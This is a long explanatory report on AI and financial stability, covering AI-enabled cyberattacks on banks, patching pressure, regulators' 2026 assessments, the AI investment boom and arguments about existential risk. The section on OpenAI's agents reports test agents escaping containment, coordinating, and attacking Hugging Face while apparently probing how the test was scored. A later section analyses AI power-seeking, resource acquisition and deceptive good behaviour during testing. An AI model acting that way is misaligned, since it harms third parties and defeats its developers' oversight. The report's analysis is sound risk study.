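The missing 50 will arrive in full once the supplier recovers, but by then the bank can no longer repay all its depositors. If it misses its own payments instead, the banks waiting for that money face the same choice. An overnight loan of 20 would prevent both outcomes at almost no cost. An outage therefore becomes dangerous when it outlasts banks' cash and credit, or when lenders stop lending because they can't tell which banks the attack has damaged.

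The next step is a loss of confidence. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) argues that even temporary disruptions, if they recur or coincide, could make the system look fragile and lead people to move their money somewhere that seems safer. The International Monetary Fund's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) likewise found that extreme losses from a cyber incident could cause funding strains and raise doubts about firms' solvency.

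Unlike an ordinary bank run, a cyberattack can also destroy records. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance* describes a worst case from Britain's National Risk Register, in which an attack overwrites data central to the financial system and repairs could take years. People who doubt their account balances might then withdraw whatever they can. A central bank can replace missing cash within hours but not missing records, which a deposit insurer needs to know whom to pay.

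A bank whose systems are down can't pay out withdrawals, which slows a run at that bank. Customers of banks that still work may instead rush to withdraw their money if they fear their own bank will go down next.

### How far past incidents got

Most cyber incidents in finance have harmed one institution and left the wider system working. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) attributes this partly to the cost of advanced attacks, which rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped. Cheap AI would weaken that protection by making such attacks less expensive.

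In November 2023, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) hit the US brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) and disrupted its settlement of US government bond trades. The brokerage temporarily owed another bank, BNY Mellon, about $9 billion. ICBC supplied the money, and the problem did not spread. A smaller firm without a rich parent might have failed.

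The largest disruption was an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world, including some at banks. The ESRB cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. It did not cause a financial crisis, but firms could recover quickly because the cause was known within hours and no one was trying to make things worse.

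The IMF warned in 2024 that cyber incidents could threaten financial stability, as the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) reported. IMF research that year found modest withdrawals from some smaller American banks after attacks, but no major run. This is good evidence that the financial system can absorb isolated incidents, but weaker evidence that it could absorb a state deliberately attacking many firms at once, because that has not happened.

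### Why hurried repairs are dangerous too

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and a patch is an update that repairs it. People who find a serious flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and allow about 90 days for a patch before they publish the details. Banks then test the patch, because a bad update, like an attack, can stop a payment system.

Both delays are tolerable only if attackers need time as well. According to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), experts used to take days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, and frontier models can now do it in minutes or hours. If critical flaws emerge faster than a bank can test the patches, the bank must either leave known flaws open or install updates it has not properly checked.

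Suppose one patch in 500 causes an outage. A bank that installs 25 patches a month has an outage about every 20 months. If it has to install 20 times as many, it has one outage a month, or two if shorter testing doubles the failure rate. Outages at different banks on different days are a nuisance. But if many banks rush to install the same faulty patch from the same supplier, they fail together, as firms did in 2024. Installing the patch in stages would limit the damage, but would leave the last firms exposed for longer to the vulnerability it fixes.

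A twentyfold increase is plausible. The Bank of England reports that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, disclosed 26 vulnerabilities in its May 2026 update, up from fewer than five in a usual month, and said AI models had found most of them. By 22 May, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers.

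These are the companies' own counts, and some of Anthropic's candidates will turn out to be false alarms. But Anthropic had reported only about 7% of its candidates, which suggests that checking flaws now takes much longer than finding them. The Bank concluded that the extra repairs could create systemic risk even if AI does not soon enable reliable attacks on well-defended firms.

### The assessments of 7 July 2026

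The Bank and the ESRB both published assessments of frontier AI and cyber risk on 7 July. The ESRB had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It warned that no fully effective way to mitigate the risk yet exists. (The European Central Bank had already asked large banks for action plans by 31 October.)

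The Bank's Financial Policy Committee was less categorical. It set out three scenarios, which it offered as illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Scenario | What happens to attackers and defenders | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Attackers gain new capabilities slowly, and firms adapt quickly | Constant patching, occasional outages and dependence on a few AI suppliers |
| Alternative | AI improves, but reliable attacks on well-defended targets remain out of reach; smaller firms and suppliers lag behind | A failure at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, that hits many firms at once |
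| Worst case | AI improves fast, attackers get it quickly, and firms adapt too slowly | Attacks on the same flaws at many firms, with disruption to payments, trading and settlement |

The worst case closely resembles the way a supplier's failure can lead to a run. The alternative scenario may be the most useful for supervisors, because the system is still vulnerable even though the largest banks defend themselves well.

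The ESRB also described three hypothetical cases, without estimating how likely they are. In the mildest, criminals rob smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. In another, foreign intelligence services spy on European banks for months while the system keeps running. In the most severe, a hostile state disrupts payment and settlement systems while spreading false information to frighten the public.

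Much of the evidence behind both assessments comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Models released in late 2025 completed 34% of it on average, according to the ESRB, and the newest models of spring 2026 could complete all of it. The Bank adds that the newest models completed AISI's second network simulation, which no earlier model had done. In a separate challenge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to complete a task that takes a human expert around 12 hours.

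The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, also relied on AISI's tests. A BIS bulletin reports that Mythos solved 68.6% of the expert-level problems in a set of 95 narrower tasks, each with a planted flaw. Agreement between these authorities is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are partly relying on the same test results.

The simulated networks in these tests were small and nobody was defending them, so success does not show that a model could reliably attack a major bank without detection. The ESRB's warning nevertheless describes models as capable of "autonomously executing full-scale cyber-attacks". In its longer note, the ESRB explains that AI agents can form part of an automated attack, but that not every part of the chain is fully autonomous. The Bank's more cautious wording fits the evidence better. But AISI thinks its tests may understate what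 the models can do at their best, and more capable models appeared later in 2026.

### The International Monetary Fund's October warning

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) followed on 13 October. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises its three main concerns as a fall in AI-related share prices, a jump in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. Only the third involves attacks that use AI. Vamvakidis and Wu say that frontier models could speed up both attack and defence, but do not name Mythos or any other model.

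In more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to patch a flaw before attackers used it. That is more than double the share in 2021, when makers typically had close to 300 days. The share rose by 20 percentage points in a year, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

These figures show that defenders have less time, but they are weak evidence that frontier AI is the reason. The share must have been below about 35% in 2021 and was around 50% in 2025, which means much of the increase came before Mythos Preview existed. The statistic also covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so it excludes the many that firms repaired in time.

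The Fund wrote in its report that the three risks "by themselves do not necessarily threaten financial stability" but could become systemic if existing weaknesses amplify them, as quoted in MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Weak banks are one example. In the Fund's stress test, which simulated an economic downturn rather than a cyberattack, banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require. Those banks would be least able to absorb losses or borrow if an attack came during a downturn.

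In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international group of financial authorities, warned G20 ministers about frontier models and cyber risk, according to the FSB (2026).

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The Fund's warning came during a wave of attacks on South Korean financial firms. By 5 October, the attacks had hit seven firms and affected more than 67,000 people (Park, 2026, *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*). By 14 October, they had hit 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

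The attackers took names, contact details, identity numbers and, in some cases, loan application details, which criminals could use to make fraudulent calls more convincing. They did not get into the separate networks that handle deposits, loans and transfers, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hacking spree exposes cracks in financial sector security*. The attacks therefore harmed customers' privacy without starting the sequence of missed payments that leads to a run. Two of the five largest banks, Woori and NH Nonghyup, reported attacks but no leak of customer data, according to the same newspaper's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*.

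Weak suppliers and slow detection are still worrying. The largest leak from any of the major commercial banks, at Shinhan Bank, appears to have come through an outside system for loan brokers, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*, so a weak supplier let attackers reach a well-protected bank's customers. Shinhan took over 15 hours to detect its breach, Hana Bank nearly 42 and KB Kookmin Bank nearly 68, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. An attacker who wanted to disrupt services rather than copy data could do a lot in that time.

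How much AI contributed to the attacks is uncertain. President Lee Jae Myung spoke of signs that the attackers had used AI, while the chairman of the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, said only that he could not rule it out. Mint reported in early October that the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks. CrowdStrike later concluded that a person in China had probably used AI tools. The authorities also found ordinary failings, such as weak authentication, and a review of 555 firms found security deficiencies at 130. AI may have mattered mainly by letting a few people try to break into many firms quickly.

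### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

A person apparently chose the targets in South Korea, but nobody had told the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face to do so. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI and escaped the environment meant to contain them. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so the two July assessments could not take it into account.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that some 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI says in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it traced the attack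 to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

Commentators soon connected the Hugging Face intrusion to finance. Axadle's *IMF warns of elevated AI market correction risk and cyber threats* mentions it as background to the Fund's warning, and the Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial does so in discussing the bank attacks. But the bank attacks appear to be a case of people misusing AI. Only incidents like the intrusion, in which the agents did something that neither their developer nor any user wanted, bear directly on loss of control.

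The incident is a long way from an existential catastrophe. The agents were in a test that rewarded hacking, which makes it less surprising that they hacked something else, and OpenAI contained them. According to the Bank of England, METR had concluded in May that the leading companies' internal agents could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission, but could not do so robustly. The July intrusion supports the view that agents can get out of a controlled environment, but does not show that they could stay out for long.

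Misuse and loss of control also call for different remedies. Police can arrest criminals who misuse AI, and AI companies can close their accounts. Neither step would stop an agent that has escaped from a developer's own test, so a bank under attack would depend on the developer to notice the escape and shut the agent down.

### Could defenders gain more in the end?

Defenders have some lasting advantages. A software company can use AI to check its own code for flaws before release, with full access that outside attackers usually lack. Shared suppliers can spread failures, but when one of them fixes a flaw in widely used software, every customer who installs the patch benefits. The BIS's *When machines attack* points out that AI can also help banks detect intruders and respond to them faster. The ESRB expects defence to benefit more than attack in the longer term, as in previous technological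 shifts. This is reasonable, but the ESRB offers no measurements to support it.

The transition is the difficult part. An attacker needs only one flaw that a bank has missed, whereas the bank has to find, test and repair many, some of them in old systems that it can barely update. Suppose a bank learns of 100 serious flaws a month and repairs them all, with no backlog. AI then raises discoveries to 300 a month, but the bank can safely repair only 200. After a year, it has 1,200 known flaws waiting for repair. If discoveries then fall to 150 a month as the old flaws begin to run out, clearing the backlog takes another two years. The ESRB also expects the benefits for defenders to arrive gradually over the next few years.

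Restricting the best models gives defenders a head start only if those defenders can use the models. Anthropic and OpenAI initially gave selected companies and governments access to their most capable cyber models. The ESRB reported that Anthropic later withdrew access to its latest models, citing US export controls, which left European banks dependent on decisions made in Washington. Smaller banks are at a further disadvantage because they pay almost as much as large banks for specialist staff and software.

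The head start is also short. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, and that users can often remove the open-weight models' safeguards easily. On that estimate, anyone could download a rough equivalent of the spring 2026 models by around the end of the year, when the bank in the example would still be adding to its backlog.

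## What does the AI investment boom have to do with these risks?

The AI investment boom poses a systemic risk because it could cause a financial crisis even if no bank used AI. Investors have paid very high prices for shares in AI companies, and lenders now finance many of the data centres those companies need. If AI earns less than they expect, the losses could spread as they have after earlier booms. The boom's connection to existential risk is much less direct. Investors might push developers to neglect safety, and interest rates might indicate whether investors expect a catastrophe.

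### Two meanings of "AI risk"

Officials who warn about AI and financial stability are often referring to the money invested in AI. One example is *Risks from AI valuations, fiscal imbalances and geoeconomic tensions* (2026), the European Central Bank's press release on its latest stability review. Bentzien's *Vujcic* reports on a speech that Boris Vujčić, the bank's vice-president, gave on 16 November. Vujčić said that a year earlier the AI-related weaknesses were mostly overpriced shares and the chance of a sudden change in investors' mood. He has since added borrowing, concentrated exposures, faster adoption of AI, and cyberattacks.

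Borrowing and concentrated exposures are risks from how AI companies are financed, while adoption and cyberattacks are risks from how people use AI. The two kinds of risk also need different remedies, since rules on how banks test their models would not protect a bank that uses no AI but has lent to the owner of a data centre. They could still occur together. If an AI supplier ran out of money, banks that rely on its models might lose the service just as AI shares were falling.

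### Borrowing for data centres

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026) examines how companies are paying for the boom. According to Infobae's *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA* (2026), the ECB expects capital spending by large US technology companies to total about $5.5 trillion by 2030. AI would need annual investment of more than 3% of US GDP from 2025 to 2032, considerably more than other major innovations needed.

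Most hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, now invest more than their operations bring in. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports that they have sold over $200 billion of bonds in the US market this year. ECB staff estimate that US stock market listings will raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. Relative to GDP, that would exceed the dotcom peak. Waves of listings have often coincided with peaks in share prices.

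Much of the borrowing does not appear as the hyperscalers' own debt. A developer builds a data centre, a hyperscaler signs a long lease on it, and the developer borrows against the rent. Under US accounting rules, the lease goes on the hyperscaler's balance sheet only once the building is available for use. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* reports that the ECB counted $4.5 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, 287% more than in 2025, implying a total of about $1.2 trillion that year. The Federal Reserve's count, which covers seven of the same companies, exceeds $3 trillion.

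The companies will pay this $4.5 trillion over many years and will get buildings, chips and computing power in return. But they have to pay even if demand for AI is lower than expected.

Some of the loans will also outlast the equipment they paid for. Suppose a company borrows $100 million over ten years to buy chips that are useful for five, and repays $10 million a year. After five years, it still owes $50 million on obsolete chips and needs money for new ones.

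In November 2025 Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's vice-president, said the boom was not directly comparable with the dotcom bubble because companies were healthier, according to Malay Mail's *ECB warns stretched AI valuations, soaring sovereign debt threaten stability* (2025). A year later the ECB saw parallels with both the dotcom and the subprime mortgage bubbles, although it did not call AI a bubble. The shift to debt makes the subprime comparison more plausible. US shares lost nearly half their value between 2000 and 2002, but the recession was mild. In 2007–09, by contrast, the losses fell on banks that had borrowed heavily.

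AI could live up to its promise and still ruin many of the lenders who finance it. TechCentral.ie reports that the ECB earlier compared AI to railways, radio and electricity, all of which transformed society after booms that ended in crashes.

### Circular deals

Chip makers and cloud companies invest in AI laboratories, which then commit to buying their chips and services. Suppose a chip maker puts $10 billion into a laboratory, and the laboratory spends it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If investors expect those sales every year and value the company at 25 times its profit, its market value rises by $175 billion.

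This is not necessarily unsound. A laboratory that finds enough paying customers can buy the next chips with its own income. If it finds too few, the chip maker loses its investment and its future orders. Telephone equipment makers financed their customers in a similar way in the late 1990s and lost billions when some of those customers failed.

Protos reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr counted over $100 billion of stakes that hyperscalers and chip makers hold in AI laboratories and cloud start-ups. Rising valuations of these stakes increasingly add to the hyperscalers' reported profits, according to Infobae. A fall in the laboratories' valuations would therefore reduce the profits of much larger companies, whose shares ordinary pension savers own.

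### How a fall would reach funds and banks

Investment funds would take the first losses if AI shares fell. US technology and AI companies make up between 16% and 26% of the shares held by euro area financial firms other than banks, according to Realtid. If those shares lost half their value, the firms' share portfolios would lose 8–13% even if every other share kept its value. Realtid's *ECB varnar* reports that savers' withdrawals could then set off fire sales.

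Funds that borrow are more fragile. In July the American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed after bets on AI made with borrowed money went wrong, and its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting very rapid progress in AI. He could be right about that progress and still lose, because a fund that borrows has to survive every fall in prices.

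Banks have lent little directly to AI companies. As of June, euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, and the borrowers had not yet drawn €11 billion of it, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. But TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* notes that banks also get a significant share of their funding from investment funds and similar firms. A fund that needs cash may withdraw it from a bank even if that bank never lent to an AI company.

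In May the ECB warned that private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, could also amplify financial stress if the expected income from AI failed to arrive, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*. Lenders are already more cautious. Hyperscalers' bonds have lost value relative to those of other companies with the same credit rating, which may mean investors think the ratings are too generous.

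The Brussels Times reports that the ECB considers banks "well positioned" to absorb shocks but thinks safeguards elsewhere are "less developed". A fall in AI shares alone would therefore probably hurt savers more than it would hurt banks. Many funds hold both AI shares and government bonds, so the outcome could be much worse if the fall coincided with a bond sell-off, which Vujčić considers possible.

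### The Citrini scenario

The ECB is concerned that AI will earn too little, but in February 2026 Citrini Research, a macroeconomic research firm, alarmed investors with a scenario in which AI works so well that it wrecks the economy.

Citrini's essay, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, looks back from an imagined June 2028. Companies have replaced well-paid office workers with AI, and those workers have cut their spending. Companies that lose sales save money by buying more AI and cutting more jobs. Professionals then default on mortgages that lenders had thought very safe. Unemployment passes 10% and US shares fall 38% from their peak. Citrini presented this as a scenario, not a forecast.

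The essay spread quickly on social media, and on Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. Shares in IBM and the software company Datadog fell, while shares in the supermarket chain Kroger and the cleaning-products maker Clorox rose. Worries about new tariffs also contributed, as did Anthropic's recent announcement that its software could modernise the old programs that many IBM customers still use.

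Critics, including the trading firm Citadel Securities, thought companies would adopt AI more slowly and that higher productivity would raise incomes. The effect on total spending depends partly on how much of the money companies save gets spent. Suppose a company replaces a worker who earned $100,000 and spent $90,000 of it with an AI service that costs $20,000, and the AI supplier spends everything it receives. The $80,000 saved goes to shareholders, or to customers through lower prices. If the recipients spend half of it, total spending falls from $90,000 to $60,000. If they spend all of it, total spending rises to $100,000.

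Citrini's scenario therefore depends on the winners saving much of their gains, and on central banks and governments doing too little to replace the lost spending. Both are possible, at least for some years. In early nineteenth-century Britain, output per worker rose for decades while wages barely grew, a period economists call Engels' pause. But even the full scenario is a deep recession, from which people could recover.

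### Does investor pressure make AI less safe?

Some critics of the AI industry argue that investors push developers to build and release more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. If they are right, the investment boom would both inflate share prices and speed up work that might lead to a loss of control.

Long contracts are one way this could happen. OpenAI has a $300 billion contract with Oracle for computing power, reportedly over about five years. That would be $5 billion a month if spread evenly. A laboratory that left the machines idle for three months while it fixed a safety problem would still owe $15 billion. Delaying a single release would cost much less, since the laboratory could use the machines to run its older models.

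Investors also can lose no more than they put in, so everyone else bears the rest of the damage from a disaster.

Some evidence suggests that investors influence how AI laboratories are run. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investor, agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a more conventional company by the end of the year. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within five days under pressure from staff and investors. This suggests that staff and investors had power over the company, but it is weaker evidence of how that power affected safety, because the board had not accused Altman of a particular safety failure. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he did not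 specifically blame investors.

On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic both limited access to their most capable cyber models at first, which presumably cost them sales. Investors also have reasons to want caution, because an accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and a collapse in the share price. Developers might race even without outside investors. The founders of Google and Meta control most of the shareholder votes, and the companies can pay for much of their AI research from advertising, yet both compete hard.

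Investor pressure probably speeds up development somewhat, but its effect is hard to separate from that of rivalry between companies and between countries. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, which Protos describes as a $1 trillion flotation, may provide better evidence. Listed companies have to disclose more about their risks and face questions about profits every quarter.

A crash might not make AI safer. Developers with less money would train fewer large models, but they might cut safety research first because it brings in little revenue.

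### Would interest rates reveal an expected catastrophe?

People who expect the world to end soon have little reason to save. People who expect to be enormously rich soon have little reason to save either. If either belief became common, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024). A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation, and in a simple version of their model:

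real rate = impatience + yearly extinction hazard + (risk aversion × growth)

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later just because it is sooner. The extinction hazard is the chance of extinction in a given year. Growth is the yearly rise in spending per person. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer.

Suppose investors see a 20% chance of extinction over the next 20 years, spread evenly. The chance of surviving all 20 years is 80%, so the hazard h satisfies e^(−20h) = 0.8. This gives h = −ln(0.8)/20, or about 1.1% a year. The table assumes impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1.

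| What investors expect | Impatience | Hazard | Risk aversion × growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 1.5%, no extinction risk | 1% | 0 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth of 1.5%, 20% chance of extinction over 20 years | 1% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Growth of 30%, for certain | 1% | 0 | 30% | 31% |

A chance of explosive growth raises long-term interest rates much less than certainty would. After 20 years of 30% growth, people would be about 190 times as rich, and the money from a bond would hardly matter to them. To someone buying a 20-year bond today, a 20% chance of that future is therefore almost the same as a 20% chance that nobody will be alive to collect. Either one raises the 20-year rate by about 1.1 percentage points, so bond rates would be nearly the same whichever possibility investors had in mind.

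*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses similar reasoning to argue that investors do not expect AI to transform the economy by 2043, because expecting either a good or a bad outcome would mean high interest rates. By that logic, the higher long-term rates of late 2026 should mean investors have begun to expect one or the other.

Ordinary causes explain those rates better than expectations of extinction do. Vujčić attributes the pressure on long-term bond yields to government debt, inflation worries, political uncertainty and heavy borrowing by hyperscalers, among other things. France's ten-year borrowing cost rose above 5% in October for the first time since 2002, and the ECB cited concerns specific to France. In the United States, some policymakers raised the possibility of a half-point increase in December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial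 stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). The AI boom can also push up rates because AI companies compete with governments for lenders.

The formula is also very sensitive to its assumptions. If risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, the real rate in the table's first row rises from 2.5% to 4%, a bigger change than a one-in-five chance of extinction makes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a related model to examine how much existential risk would be worth accepting for faster growth, and it also found its results "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion.

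Some fears about AI would lower interest rates. People who expect to lose their jobs, for example, may save more, which makes borrowing cheaper. Investors who expect extinction also have no easy way to profit from it. They can bet that rates will rise, but they win only if others come to share their fear while there is still time to collect. The formula covers only extinction, so it cannot measure fear of an existential catastrophe that people survive.

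Low real interest rates would be some evidence that investors do not think extinction is both near and likely. They could not rule out a smaller risk, because a 2% chance of extinction over 20 years would raise the real rate by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary bond market movements.

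## Could harm that passes through finance become an existential catastrophe?

Harm that passes through finance could in principle become an existential catastrophe, but nobody has shown a complete route. Crashes and bank runs destroy wealth and jobs, and societies have recovered from every one so far. An existential catastrophe would require something that permanently prevented recovery. The literature on AI risk suggests three possibilities: an AI system that defeats attempts to stop it, an economy that people no longer control, and institutions too weak to contain the next disaster. There is some evidence for the early steps in each case, but none for the last step.

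### Why societies recover from financial crises

A financial crisis mostly destroys claims on wealth, while factories, farms and skills survive. After the 1929 crash, US output fell by more than a quarter, about a quarter of workers were unemployed by 1933, and some 9,000 banks failed. Output passed its 1929 level within about seven years. After the 2007–09 crisis, recovery took about four years.

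Governments can also suspend the rules that make a crisis worse. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading shares for more than four months when the First World War began, and Britain let many debtors postpone payment. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week. When the sound banks reopened, customers brought their money back. Later that year Congress cancelled contract clauses that let creditors demand payment in gold.

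This is strong evidence that a crash is not existential by itself, but its political consequences can be much worse than its economic ones. Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found in 2022 that after the German bank Danatbank collapsed in July 1931, the Nazi vote rose more in cities more exposed to its failure. The collapse was only one of many causes of what followed, and even the Second World War, which killed tens of millions of people, was not an existential catastrophe. Still, this case is the best historical reason to take seriously the idea that financial harm can lead to something far worse.

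### An AI system that acquires money

The first argument comes from the literature on AI takeover. Bostrom and others argue that AI systems with very different final goals would benefit from the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Applied to money, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers build a highly capable AI system that pursues goals they did not intend. (Some evidence, from much less capable systems.)
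2. Money would help with most such goals, because it buys computing power, services and human help. (Good theoretical support, under certain conditions.)
3. The system would therefore try to get far more money than anyone intended. (Disputed.)
4. It could earn, borrow or steal enough before people stopped it. (Conjecture, though human criminals provide partial precedents.)
5. It could turn those resources into control that people could never take back. (Conjecture.)

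The second premise is the least controversial. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which notes that there are many ways to resist the wider argument, accepts without hesitation that money helps with many goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a limited proof. Suppose a system can choose from a set of plans Π₁, and extra resources enlarge this to a set Π₂ that contains all the old plans. Then:

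best expected result from Π₂ ≥ best expected result from Π₁

Money can give an AI system more plans to choose from. These extra options never hurt, provided the old plans keep their value and don't become harder to carry out. If the best old plan scores 8, adding a plan that scores 6 leaves the best score at 8, while adding one that scores 12 raises it to 12. In finance, that condition often fails. A system that moves a large sum may attract an investigator and lose options it already had, so even a system that benefits from money might do better with a limited amount.

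The third premise is harder to defend, because something can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking as a statistical tendency across many possible objectives, which doesn't require a humanlike desire for power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that a very capable system might usually find a specialised method that works better than gathering general power. For example, a system that has to shorten a hospital's waiting list would probably gain more from a better timetable than from a hedge fund. The paper replies that massive resources would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate ones.

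Financial goals are often open-ended because profit has no natural limit. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that people may deliberately train models to acquire resources, because this makes them better at valuable economic work. That makes the third premise more plausible for a trading system than for a translation program. But making money in an account its firm assigned to it falls far short of seeking control over the firm, let alone over everyone else.

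There is little direct evidence. The deception experiments in finance do little to show whether models have lasting aims of their own. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face exceeded their instructions, but apparently to get information about a test, not money. In a 2023 review, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes, Rose Hadshar judged that the evidence on power-seeking by misaligned systems did not justify near-certainty in either direction, so the existential risk could be large or nonexistent. The 2026 incidents make the first premise more credible but add little support for the last two.

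### Would identity checks and financial controls stop it?

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and an AI system cannot open an ordinary bank account in its own name. It would need a person or company to act for it, or a cryptocurrency wallet. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot, but the chatbot still relied on its human creator.

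Identity checks do not stop human criminals. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. The checks would therefore slow a capable AI system and create chances to detect it, but they would not reliably stop it.

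The sums are still small next to what the most advanced AI costs. If OpenAI's contract with Oracle costs $5 billion a month, the Bybit money would cover about nine days of it. Running copies of an existing model is much cheaper than training a new one, so a system might need far less. But it would have to keep paying, and its suppliers could cut it off once they learned who the customer was.

Suspending markets has a similar effect. Authorities could freeze bank accounts and halt trading, and many stablecoin issuers can freeze individual tokens. These measures would not undo purchases the system had already made. Money gives its holder power only while other people accept it and honour their contracts. The fifth premise therefore requires the system to convert its money into something that no longer depends on their cooperation, and this step has the least evidence.

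The best-known general reply to arguments of this kind is the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled that out. They also argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. The layers of protection they mention include financial controls.

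The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress in AI, answered them directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group disputes that control is enough without alignment, and that policymakers can label a risk speculative and then give it low priority. Its main reason is that it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which would produce systems able to get past obstacles that look solid today.

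Most of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become, and evidence from banks cannot settle it. Banks designed their controls for dishonest people. Those controls would probably be a serious obstacle to a system of roughly human ability, as they are to most fraudsters. Nobody knows how they would perform against a much more capable system, especially one that behaved well in every early test to reach a position of trust. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that AI will help to solve, which may be right but is also a prediction.

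### An economy that stops depending on people

The second argument involves no theft and no takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of individually sensible decisions to let AI do more. They make six core claims, which reduce to five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and consent. (Considerable evidence.)
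2. AI will replace people in most work and most decisions, including decisions about investment. (Disputed.)
3. Voters, consumers and workers will then have much less power to steer these systems. (Plausible, with partial historical parallels.)
4. Loss of influence in one system will spread to the others instead of prompting them to correct it. (Disputed.)
5. The loss will become permanent, and could leave people unable to secure even basic necessities. (Conjecture.)

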